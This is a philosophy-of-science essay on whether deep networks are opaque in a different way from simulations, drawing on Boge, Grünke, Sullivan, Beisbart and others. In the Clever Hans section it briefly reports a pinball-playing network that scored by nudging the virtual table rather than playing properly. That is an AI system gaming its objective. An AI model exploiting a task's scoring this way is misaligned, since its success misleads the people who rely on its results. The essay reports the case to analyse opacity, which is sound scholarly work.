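Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, also make opacity depend on what people want to know. They criticise using linear models and decision trees as the standard of transparency for all other models. Researchers who study human vision may find a deep network more transparent than a list of rules, because the network shows how a structure somewhat like the brain could recognise objects. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque,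 since neither describes the mechanism.

### Levels of description

The idea that a description may be missing suggests looking at a computation on several levels. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three forms of transparency. A system is functionally transparent to people who know its algorithm as a whole. It is structurally transparent if they know how the code carries out the algorithm, and run-transparent if they know how the code runs on a particular machine with particular data. For the oscillator, the three forms come to this:

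| Form | What the simulation's author knows | What the network's maker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The spring pulls and friction slows the weight, in small steps of time | The program multiplies, adds and applies tanh, but how this accounts for friction is unclear |
| Structural | Two lines of code, repeated a thousand times | A few lines of code that could serve many other tasks |
| Run | The starting state, the machine and its rounding errors | The same, along with the weights and perhaps the training data |

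The network's code is as easy to read as the simulation's, but it contains much less information about the oscillator. Only the list of weights, which the program reads in as data, distinguishes this network from one that predicts house prices. The maker of the oscillator network can know the algorithm, the code, the machine and every weight, and still not know how friction affects the answer. The maker lacks a description of the algorithm at a higher level than multiplication. Researchers found such descriptions for the networks that add numbers on a clock face, where one network used angles and another used halfway points. The author of a simulation starts with the higher-level description, whereas the maker of a network may obtain one only later, or never.

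Facchini and Termine think Creel's scheme focuses too much on a system's inner workings and neglects the information the system may learn from data. Their taxonomy includes *access opacity* and *link opacity*. Access opacity means that people have limited access to the elements they need to explain, predict or control the system, where access to an element means knowing where it is and what role it plays. Secrecy, a lack of skill or the system's complexity can prevent this access. Access opacity can affect the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. For example, engineers may transform the training data so heavily before use that nobody can make sense of them or recover their original form. Link opacity arises when a model that scientists use to study a phenomenon outside the system provides too little information about the phenomenon's causes, mechanisms or laws.

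This taxonomy separates cases that are easy to confuse. Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths of light had no access opacity, since anyone could see what each symbol did, but it had link opacity until Bohr connected it to the atom. The friction in the oscillator network has access opacity because nobody knows where in the network it is. A tuned climate parameter can have access opacity too. The modeller knows where the fall-speed factor for ice crystals is, but may not know its full role if it also corrects an error in the low clouds. So although networks are harder to study, the same category covers their hidden units and some of a simulation's parameters.

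### What a demon could know

To find out whether more time and memory would remove an opacity, we can imagine somebody with no shortage of either. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, do this. They first write Humphreys's definitions and their own in logical form. Let i be a piece of information about a process p. Leaving out a condition about the agent's nature, their definitions are:

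p is opaque to X at t: ∃i (i is relevant to X at t, and X does not know i at t)

p is essentially opaque to X: ∀t ∃i (the same)

p is fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀t ∃i (the same)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Because "for every time" comes before "there is", the missing piece can change from one time to the next. A simulation would be essentially opaque to a person who could check any of its steps but always forgot some of the others, because that person would never know all the steps at once.

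Taken literally, the definition of fundamental opacity also covers a process that nobody ever bothers to study, so "every X" has to include agents who could exist as well as those who do. Boge and Grünke imagine such an agent, a demon borrowed from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 described an intelligence so vast that nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Their demon needs only to know a program and its starting conditions, calculate vastly faster than people, and be able to analyse errors in the hardware and software. They call an opacity *contingent* if it depends on an agent's limits, as it does when this demon could overcome it. An opacity is fundamental only if the demon could not overcome it either.

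They count information as relevant if it helps to justify the output or gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. Knowing what a network's weights encode can give such insight, so on this account someone who doesn't know this is missing a relevant element of the process.

The demon would have no trouble with simulations. ATLAS, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, uses simulations that can involve about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million once compiled into machine instructions. Physicists choose between models and parameters at every stage, and nobody can follow all the consequences. Boge and Grünke attribute this opacity to complexity, but they also point out that people overcome much of it without a demon. The simulation code comes with about 70,000 lines of comments, and automatic tests check the parts and how they work together.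 Where two stages of the simulation could produce the same particles, a procedure rejects the duplicates.

Boge and Grünke attribute some of deep learning's opacity to the method itself. During training, the machine adjusts its weights without a researcher directing each step, and researchers cannot tell from the final weights which steps led to them. Complexity also contributes. The Higgs network of Baldi and colleagues, for example, has five hidden layers of 300 units, with about 2.4 trillion paths through them. But Boge and Grünke regard the opacity that comes from the method as different in kind.

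Deep learning's opacity is still contingent, because a demon that knew the training data and the starting weights could repeat the training run. Without them, the demon might be unable to reconstruct the run, since different starting weights can lead to the same final ones. But losing the starting weights is a failure of record-keeping, like failing to document how a climate model was tuned.

What-opacity, or not knowing what a network learned, is the more important case. The oscillator network takes two numbers as input. At 32 bits each, that gives 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years, but the demon could tabulate the network's answer to every one. It could then go through all possible formulas in order of length until it found one that came close to the table, such as new v = 0.998v − 0.04x, without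 having to think of friction beforehand. The Higgs classifier takes 21 measurements, which at 32 bits each gives roughly 10²⁰² possible inputs, too many for any real computer to try but not for the demon.

So unlimited time and memory would remove most of this ignorance. In this respect a network is more like the long book than like Linear A, and this fits Boge's later concession that AI adds no deeper level of opacity. But the demon does not find the formula by reading through the computation. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, who has checked every calculation, would need a new investigation to find it. Boge can still say that something different is unknown, even though a powerful enough mind could discover it.

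Chess is a useful test case because people wrote its rules and know them completely. Grünke, in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, compares a traditional chess program, Stockfish, with AlphaZero, which relies on a neural network. At the time, Stockfish's programmers had written down what makes a position good, such as a safe king. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. An imaginary being that could calculate every possible game would know the true value of every position and could list all of AlphaZero's mistakes. It would still need to study the network to find out what AlphaZero had learned, such as whether anything in the network corresponds to king safety.

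Boge and Grünke suspect that the demon would still fail to identify the physics behind some patterns that networks find. If a future collider produced data at new energies and a network picked out an unexpected pattern, the demon could work out what function the network computes, but the physics behind the pattern is not in the program. Planing, the method that Chang and colleagues used to remove one quantity at a time from the data, can narrow down the explanations within a theory physicists already have, but no known procedure lists every theory that anyone might propose. This problem is model-opacity, which Boge and Grünke speculate is fundamental. Laplace's original demon would not have it, since that demon already knows the laws of nature.

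Model-opacity is a serious obstacle, but it is older than neural networks. Boge and Grünke compare it with the pattern in the light of hydrogen that Johann Balmer described in 1885, which nobody could explain for decades. They also connect it with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, which is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own.

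Boge and Grünke compare the opacity that comes from the method with the opacity of measuring instruments. After ATLAS installed a new inner layer in its detector, physicists had to use particle collisions to map the layer's material, down to individual capacitors, even though people had designed and built it. So Boge and Grünke hold that networks and simulations are opaque in different ways, but that neither kind of opacity is unique to computers.

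### The dispute about simulation in 2009

Philosophers once had the same argument about simulation. Buijsman and Durán (2024) recall in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that most philosophers accepted simulation as a scientific advance because it let researchers work with mathematics that had been out of reach. Philosophers disagreed about whether it was philosophically new. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss denied that simulation requires a new metaphysics, epistemology, semantics or methodology. They argued that its problems are not specific to simulation and are mostly variants of ones philosophers had already discussed elsewhere. Humphreys replied, in the paper that defined opacity, that a philosophy of science built around human abilities no longer works when scientific methods exceed those abilities.

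Both sides could agree that nobody can check a large simulation by hand, and that scientists had long relied on instruments and colleagues they could not check. They disagreed about whether methods that exceed human abilities pose a new philosophical problem or a larger version of an old one.

Boge's critics reason much as Frigg and Reiss did. They point to earlier cases, such as tuned parameters, kernel machines and Balmer's formula, and conclude that networks raise nothing new. But Humphreys's claim about simulation rested on a difference of degree. The oscillator run differs from an hour of supercomputing mainly in the number of steps, yet only the oscillator run is short enough for a person to check. If this boundary makes simulation philosophically new, as Humphreys thought, critics can't dismiss the opacity of networks because it differs only in degree from that of older methods. If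 differences of degree never matter, simulation was not new either. Anyone who accepts one claim and rejects the other would have to find reasons in the details of the two cases.

Boge also has to show more than Humphreys, who needed to show only that people had lost the ability to check something. Boge has to show that there is something else people don't know, and that simulations and older models don't already leave them ignorant of it.

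### The tests applied to four models

The simplest case to compare with a deep network is a large simulation without tuned parameters, such as a calculation of planetary orbits over millions of years from known masses. The other two are a climate model with tuned parameters and a regression that uses the activity of 5,000 genes to predict how tumours respond to a drug.

| Test | Large untuned simulation | Tuned climate model | Regression with 5,000 genes | Deep network |
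|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people may not know | Why the known assumptions lead to the outcome | The same, and what the tuned parameters compensate for | What the weights of overlapping genes mean | Which features the output depends on, and what the hidden units calculate |
| Where the ignorance comes from | The length of the computation | The length, interacting approximations and fitting to observations | The number of genes and the overlap between them | Automated fitting, which also forms the intermediate quantities, and size |
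| Whether time and memory would remove it | Yes | Mostly, but judging the parameters also takes observations | Not where several sets of weights fit the data equally well | Mostly, but linking the features to the world also takes other evidence |
| What helps | Testing parts and comparing results with exact solutions | Replacing parts and comparing parameters with measurements | Fewer variables or more varied data | Planing, probing and altering the network |

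The network differs from the untuned simulation in what is unknown, why it is unknown and what would help. Boge's contrast is convincing here, because the programmer knows what each number in the orbit calculation stands for, while the maker of the network doesn't know this about the network's numbers. The test of time and memory is the only one that doesn't clearly separate the two.

The contrast with the climate model is weaker. People may not know why either model succeeds, partly because both contain numbers fitted to data. Some remedies also work the same way, by changing one part and observing the effect. Researchers replaced the cloud formula in ICON-A, and Nanda and colleagues blocked ten signals in the network that adds numbers. But the climate researchers already knew which part was the cloud formula, whereas Nanda and colleagues first had to discover the signals.

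Even in an old and simple model like the regression, unlimited computing can leave some questions unanswered. When two genes are always active together, different pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and only data from tumours in which one gene is active without the other could help researchers choose between them. But researchers chose the genes as variables and know what each one measures, whereas nobody chose what a network's hidden units calculate. This is the clearest difference between the network and the other three models, although older stacked ensembles, in which one fitted model feeds another, resemble the network in this respect to some extent.

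### Facts and the word "kind"

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Buijsman and Durán note that networks, unlike other statistical models such as regressions, contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, and that networks adjust their own weights, which are too numerous for people to inspect. Using Humphreys's definition, they conclude that networks have a high degree of opacity. Boge starts from almost the same observations and concludes that networks have a second dimension of opacity. No experiment could show which conclusion is right, because the answer depends on whether we classify opacity by what people do not know, which gives two kinds, or measure it by how hard an outcome is to understand, which gives one scale.

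Another verbal difference concerns novelty. When Boge and Grünke call the opacity of networks different in kind, they do not mean that it is unprecedented. Boge made a much stronger claim in 2022, that no other scientific model has a counterpart to what-opacity. That claim is factual, and kernel machines and tuned simulations count against it.

Researchers could also investigate other disagreements that are factual. Søgaard holds that an expert can say why any small model gives its outputs, so no small model is opaque in that sense. If so, the meaninglessness of the weights adds no opacity to a small network. Psychologists could give people a small network and a small regression with the same number of parameters, and ask them how each model's output would change if an input changed. If people did equally well with both, this would support Søgaard. If they did much worse with the network,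 the meaninglessness of its weights would be a source of opacity separate from size.

Nobody knows how much of the success of tuned simulations comes from errors that cancel out. Modellers could estimate this by replacing one part of a model at a time, retuning the model and recording how much the other parameters change. Large changes would suggest that simulations are more like neural networks, while small ones would support Boge's view that the two differ in kind.

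It is also uncertain whether what large networks learn can usually be described briefly. If most of them resemble the language models that do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, the main obstacle to understanding them is length, as it is with simulations.

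## What each view implies for trust, understanding and discovery

Scientists who use a trained network have to decide when to believe its output and what they can learn from it. Boge's claim that networks have a second kind of opacity leads to different advice from the claim that they are just harder to follow than simulations. Some philosophers think opacity is not the main obstacle.

### Discoveries that nobody has concepts for

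Boge ended his 2022 argument by warning of what he calls the deep learning predicament, which concerns unsupervised networks, those trained without labels. In the Higgs study, the label "signal" already stood for a process that physicists had described. Without such labels, a network only groups or compresses the data according to the regularities it picks up in training.

One such network is the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Its loss is the squared distance between an event x, here a particle collision, and the reproduction x̂:

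L = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

After training on ordinary collisions, the network reproduces ordinary ones well and unusual ones badly, so a large L marks an anomaly. Suppose each collision consists of two numbers, and in ordinary collisions the second is always twice the first. An autoencoder with a single number in its middle layer can reproduce the collision (1, 2) exactly. For the collision (1, 0), the closest it can come is (0.2, 0.4), which gives an L of 0.8, so this collision stands out even though nobody described it beforehand.

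Physicists could train the network on simulated ordinary collisions, but it might then learn quirks of the simulation. Farina and colleagues, whose work Boge discusses, found that an autoencoder could still pick out anomalies when its training data contained some, as long as there were not too many. Physicists could therefore train one on real collisions and use it to look for particles that no theory predicts.

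A large L shows that a collision is unusual, but not what process caused it. Physicists would probably try to match the anomaly to existing proposals for new particles, or look for mistakes in their account of ordinary collisions. If both failed, they would need new concepts, and until they developed them, they might misinterpret the anomaly. Boge points out that this has happened in physics without any networks. When physicists discovered the muon, Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?", and Michael Faraday took about two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force.

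Boge expects an unprecedented gap between discovery and understanding when an unsupervised network in an exploratory field makes an unexpected discovery that scientists can understand only by radically changing their concepts. He thinks particle physics may soon meet these conditions, because its current theory leaves out gravity and dark matter and physicists do not know what should replace it.

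What-opacity means that physicists may not know which property of the collisions is unusual, an added difficulty that comes before the search for new concepts. They can often find out, because the autoencoder gives them a list of collisions to study by other means. In the example, comparing (1, 0) with (0.2, 0.4) shows that the second number in (1, 0) is too small for the first. The property is harder to identify if it is a complicated combination of many measurements, as it may have been in the Higgs study.

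### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) criticises his earlier argument for being too specific about when the problem arises and too vague about how networks relate to concepts. He now says that networks develop functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as human concepts in some tasks but not in others.

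Boge's evidence includes a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. They identified hidden units associated with trees, and when they switched these units off, the network generated fewer trees. Other units produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the network had learned correlations between pixels, since they aren't part of anyone's concept of a bedroom.

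A network that relies on a proxy can succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table to keep the ball passing over the switch. On a real pinball machine, that much shaking would probably end the turn.

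In the opposite case, which Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, the network relies on a feature that holds widely and helps prediction but that people have no concept for. Boge illustrates this with the pendulum network, where researchers could identify the unit for damping only because they already knew the damping constant. For a system that nobody understands, they would not know what to compare a unit's activity with.

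Boge calls the problem contingent, since networks do not have to succeed in this way. He expects interpretability methods to help, though less when people would need many new concepts at once. He also suggests that a network with real concepts could explain its findings to scientists, while one with only proxies might give nonsensical reasons. He based this suggestion on language models from 2022, so it is the part of his argument most likely to be out of date.

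A network's score does not let scientists tell these two problems apart, because in both cases the network succeeds by using a feature they do not recognise. They have to test whether the network still succeeds when conditions change, for example on data from a different detector. If it does, they still have to identify the feature before they can build a theory on it. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, who wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure without directly increasing people's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

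### Whether opacity does harm in the context of discovery

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people arrive at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting it. In 2023 Eamon Duede argued that a network's opacity need not be a problem in the context of discovery, because scientists can justify a hypothesis it suggests without relying on the network. He gave one example from mathematics and one from the study of earthquakes.

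Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on knots, which are closed loops in space. Every knot has a signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. For most knots, the space around the loop also has a natural geometry, with a volume and other measurable quantities. A network learned to predict the signature from the geometry, and attribution methods showed that it relied mainly on three of the geometric quantities. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it was close to twice the signature. They found counterexamples to their first version and then proved a corrected one:

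|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, and the injectivity radius is another geometric quantity. The proof does not involve the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the result.

In the other example, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow large earthquakes. It scored an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the usual measure of stress. The researchers then found that a few simple measures of the change in stress, already familiar to engineers, each explained more than 98 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists can test these measures on new earthquakes without using the network. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's accuracy with a model with only two fitted parameters.

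Boge thinks that opacity is most troublesome when scientists explore. This is compatible with Duede's conclusion, because Boge treats discovery as the detection of an unknown phenomenon, while Duede is concerned with how scientists arrive at hypotheses. In both of Duede's examples, the researchers could turn the network's success into a statement because they already had suitable concepts, such as volume and stress. They had overcome enough of the what-opacity to have something to prove or test. In the situation that worries Boge, nobody can yet state the hypothesis, so there is nothing to justify. Opacity is therefore harmless in discovery only if people can express what the network picked up.

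### Which checks carry over from simulation

If networks are more opaque than simulations but not opaque in a new way, the checks that modellers developed for simulations should work for networks too, and some do.

Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations its makers chose. People can verify the oscillator simulation by comparing its output with the exact solution. A network's makers can check that its code multiplies and adds correctly, but they have no equation of motion that its answers should satisfy. Verification therefore loses most of its value for networks, except in hybrids such as NeuralGCM, where people can still check the equation solver separately.

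Validating a model means checking whether its output agrees with observations. This is often easier for networks than for simulations, because networks make forecasts quickly and researchers can check thousands of them. But as with tuned climate models, a network that matches observations in familiar conditions may not match them in unfamiliar ones. When researchers removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, its global scores hardly changed, but it forecast those cyclones poorly.

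Sensitivity analysis changes one part of a model at a time to see how much the output changes. In the oscillator simulation, doubling γ shows what friction does. Doubling one weight in the oscillator network shows only that weight's effect, which nobody has a name for. Researchers can change the network's inputs instead, and they can calculate the effect of a small change directly from the network's derivatives. But they may create a situation that cannot occur. If they steepen the pressure field in a weather network's input without changing the wind, they disturb the balance between the two, and they may learn little about real weather from the output. Hakim and Masanam avoided much of this problem by starting from a steady atmosphere and adding disturbances whose effects they knew from theory.

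Robustness analysis looks for agreement between models that make different assumptions, but this agreement is valuable only if the models do not share their errors. If five models each give a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, all five are wrong in only 1 case in 100,000. If a shared flaw makes all of them wrong in 5 per cent of cases, they are all wrong at least 5,000 times as often. Networks trained on the same data from different random weights can easily share such a flaw. None of the six weather systems that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the butterfly effect properly, so a forecaster who relied on their agreement would have concluded that small errors grow slowly. A better comparison would include a numerical model or a network trained on different data, such as the version of the AIFS trained only on observations. Climate models also share ideas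 and formulas, but their makers can usually identify them.

Validation and robustness analysis carry over from simulation to deep learning, with care, but verification and sensitivity analysis become much less useful because people did not assign meanings to the network's parts. This supports Boge's view that the difference matters in practice, although tuned parameters in simulations cause a milder form of the same difficulty.

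### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek respond to the opacity of simulations with computational reliabilism, the view that a person may believe a result if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the view to AI in medicine. Doboszewski and Elder note that philosophers had already made a similar point about scientific instruments such as microscopes, which people can trust without knowing how they work.

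On this view, it hardly matters whether networks have a new kind of opacity, since a good record would justify belief in either case. But a well-known objection to reliabilism, the generality problem, is particularly awkward for networks. The same forecast belongs to many classes, and the network may be reliable for some but not others. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather well but failed on extreme storms. Its forecast of a category 5 cyclone belongs to both classes, so whether the process counts as reliable depends on which class we choose.

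A reliabilist can answer that scientists should measure reliability separately for every class of cases that matters. But scientists first have to identify those classes, which is harder when they don't know what a network has learned. A climate modeller who sees a formula for the cloud cover in a cell knows to test the model where clouds are important. A modeller can't tell from a network's weights which cases to test. A simulation's makers can still overlook an important class, but they have more information to help them find it.

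Duede (2022) also argues that relying on deep learning differs from trusting an instrument or an expert. Usually somebody understands the principles behind an instrument and can say when it will fail. An expert can give reasons for a judgement and answer questions about it. A network may be as accurate as either, but people lack comparable grounds for believing this. Duede concludes only that philosophers have not yet explained what justifies scientists' reliance on networks, not that scientists cannot rely on them.

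The contrast between networks and instruments is less sharp in practice, since the ATLAS physicists had to use collisions to map the new inner layer of their own detector. But Duede is right that performance has to count for more with a network, because the theory behind it covers its training procedure but not what it learned.

#### Independent checks in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder apply these ideas to the Event Horizon Telescope. Each pair of its radio telescopes measures a small part of the information in an image. Since there are few pairs, many different images fit the data, and researchers need further assumptions, for example about how smooth the image should be, to choose between them. The analysis takes years. The collaboration published the first image of M87*, from 2017 data, in 2019, and images from the 2018 and 2021 observations followed in 2024 and 2025. The telescope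 now observes for about a week a year, but astronomers plan to extend this to about three months and eventually to the whole year. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers should trust opaque learning methods only where other methods provide independent checks. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the neural networks interpretable. Reliability then comes from the combination of methods, and people need to know when a particular method gives the right output.

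They see the main danger in the simulations that supply the training data for some of these methods. A network cannot correct a flaw in its training data, and making the network transparent would not help.

Requiring independent checks partly conflicts with the reason for using networks, which is that the other methods are too slow. Astronomers could check only a sample. If they checked 30 images and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, because a method with that rate would get 30 in a row right about 4 per cent of the time. Checking a sample also provides little evidence about an object unlike any in it, and so far the telescope has imaged only two black holes. The advice works best for routine images of familiar objects and least well for unexpected findings, where Boge's concern also applies.

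### Evidence that links a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is link uncertainty (a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon) rather than opacity. People understood Schelling's model of segregation from the start, but they could not use it to explain real cities until surveys gave some evidence that preferences about neighbours influence where people live.

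She also argues that many hidden details do not matter. One program calculates 7! by multiplying 7 by the factorial of 6, and so on down, while another keeps a running product. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which method it contains. The exception is a model known only by its inputs and outputs. If researchers knew only that Schelling's program turns mixed boards into segregated ones, they could not learn from it that preferences might be responsible. Sullivan does not think that networks are this opaque, because their makers know how they trained and tested them, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, can give a rough idea of what a network relies on.

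To separate link uncertainty from opacity, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient | future illness, from medical records | partial |
| Melanoma classifier | skin cancer, from photographs | strong, since doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
| Face classifier | sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | very weak |

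The neural network Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 patients, and researchers tested it on 78 medical conditions. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the tests did not distinguish patients who would develop it. Sullivan concludes that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease. The network shows that medical records can be used to predict illness and suggests connections worth testing, but it does not explain why a patient falls ill.

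The melanoma classifier can help doctors understand why they should remove a particular mole, because medical research has already connected a mole's appearance with cancer. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, so it offers this understanding only for white patients. The face classifier distinguished gay men from straight men with an AUC of 0.91 when given five photographs of each man. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. But as they acknowledged, some of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, and these have no connection with prenatal hormones.

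The comparison shows that good evidence for the link matters. It does not show that opacity is unimportant, because that would require comparing networks with equally good links and different degrees of opacity. The face classifier suggests that opacity does matter, since critics could see that its link was weak only after someone had recognised that the network was using grooming and poses. Scientists have to know something about what a network learned before they can know which link needs evidence.

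In Schelling's model, someone who doesn't know the order in which households move still knows that they move because of a preference, and this rule might explain segregation. With a network, we often don't know the rule. Sullivan is therefore convincing about how-opacity, but she does not show that what-opacity is harmless.

### When a network provides an explanation

Beisbart set out to reconcile Sullivan's optimism with the widespread doubt that networks help people understand anything. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, considers a scientist who has trained a network successfully, uses it to predict some event and otherwise knows little about it. He asks what else would have to be true for the scientist to understand why the event happens. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he arrives at these conditions:

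- The network contains an explanation, such as an argument that relies on a law of nature or describes a cause, without irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it and has good reasons for doing so.
- The scientist can use it, for example to say what would have happened if the circumstances had been different.

The oscillator shows how hard it is to meet the first condition. We can write the simulation's prediction as an argument:

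The weight starts at x = 1 with v = 0 and follows x'' = −2γx' − ω²x, so at t = 10 it is at about 0.17.

The middle sentence states a law for springs with friction. For the network, the corresponding argument is:

The weight starts at x = 1 with v = 0. Its state changes every 0.01 units of time as the function f specifies, so at t = 10 it is at about x = 0.17.

Here f is the function with 1,218 fitted numbers. It may contain the law in some form, but the scientist cannot tell whether it does. Both arguments can lead to an accurate prediction, but only the first is recognisably an explanation.

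The other conditions then become difficult to meet too. The scientist can believe that the network contains a correct explanation, much as someone can believe that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address themselves. But a person cannot reason with an explanation that nobody has stated. The scientist could run the network with other inputs to learn what would happen in other circumstances, and Beisbart accepts that this is useful. He objects that the scientist and the computer are then answering such questions together, whereas we usually want to know what people understand without such help.

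Beisbart thinks that success in an extremely wide range of cases might prove that a network contains the right explanation, but that present networks have too narrow a range and may rely on correlations. Pangu-Weather supports his caution, since it did well in the tests by Hakim and Masanam but did not reproduce the butterfly effect.

When scientists know that a network contains an explanation, they have usually put much of it there. Lemos and colleagues built two of Newton's laws into their network, so Beisbart sums up their study as "explanation in, explanation out". The phrase is a little unfair, since the network still had to learn how gravity changes with distance.

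Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn from fitted models in other ways. Knüsel and Baumberger studied a random forest trained to reproduce changes in the Earth's temperature from the factors that warm or cool the planet. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human contribution. If the model represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that people caused at least part of the warming. Scientists can get this evidence by comparing the two runs, without reading an explanation from the model's trees. However, they still need evidence of the kind Sullivan asks for to tell whether the model is accurate enough for this comparison.

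### What depends on the answer

Most of this advice holds whether networks differ from simulations in kind or only in degree. Scientists should test both neural networks and tuned climate models under conditions unlike those used to train or tune them, compare them with methods that do not share their data, and collect evidence that connects them with the phenomenon under study.

The dispute matters once a network has passed these tests. If the network is opaque in the same way as a simulation, only more so, scientists can treat it as they treat simulations, using its results and exploring the model when they need to know more. If Boge is right, even perfect accuracy on every test would not show what the network learned, so researchers would need to plan separate work to learn that, such as planing, symbolic regression or reverse-engineering.

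Even this difference depends less than it seems to on whether deep learning's opacity is different in kind. Beisbart measures opacity on a single scale, yet he also thinks that scientists who want explanations must find out whether a network has captured laws or causes, because explanations require this. How much of this work is worth doing depends on the scientists' goal, for example whether Ratti's cancer biologists want to explain tumours or only to sort them.
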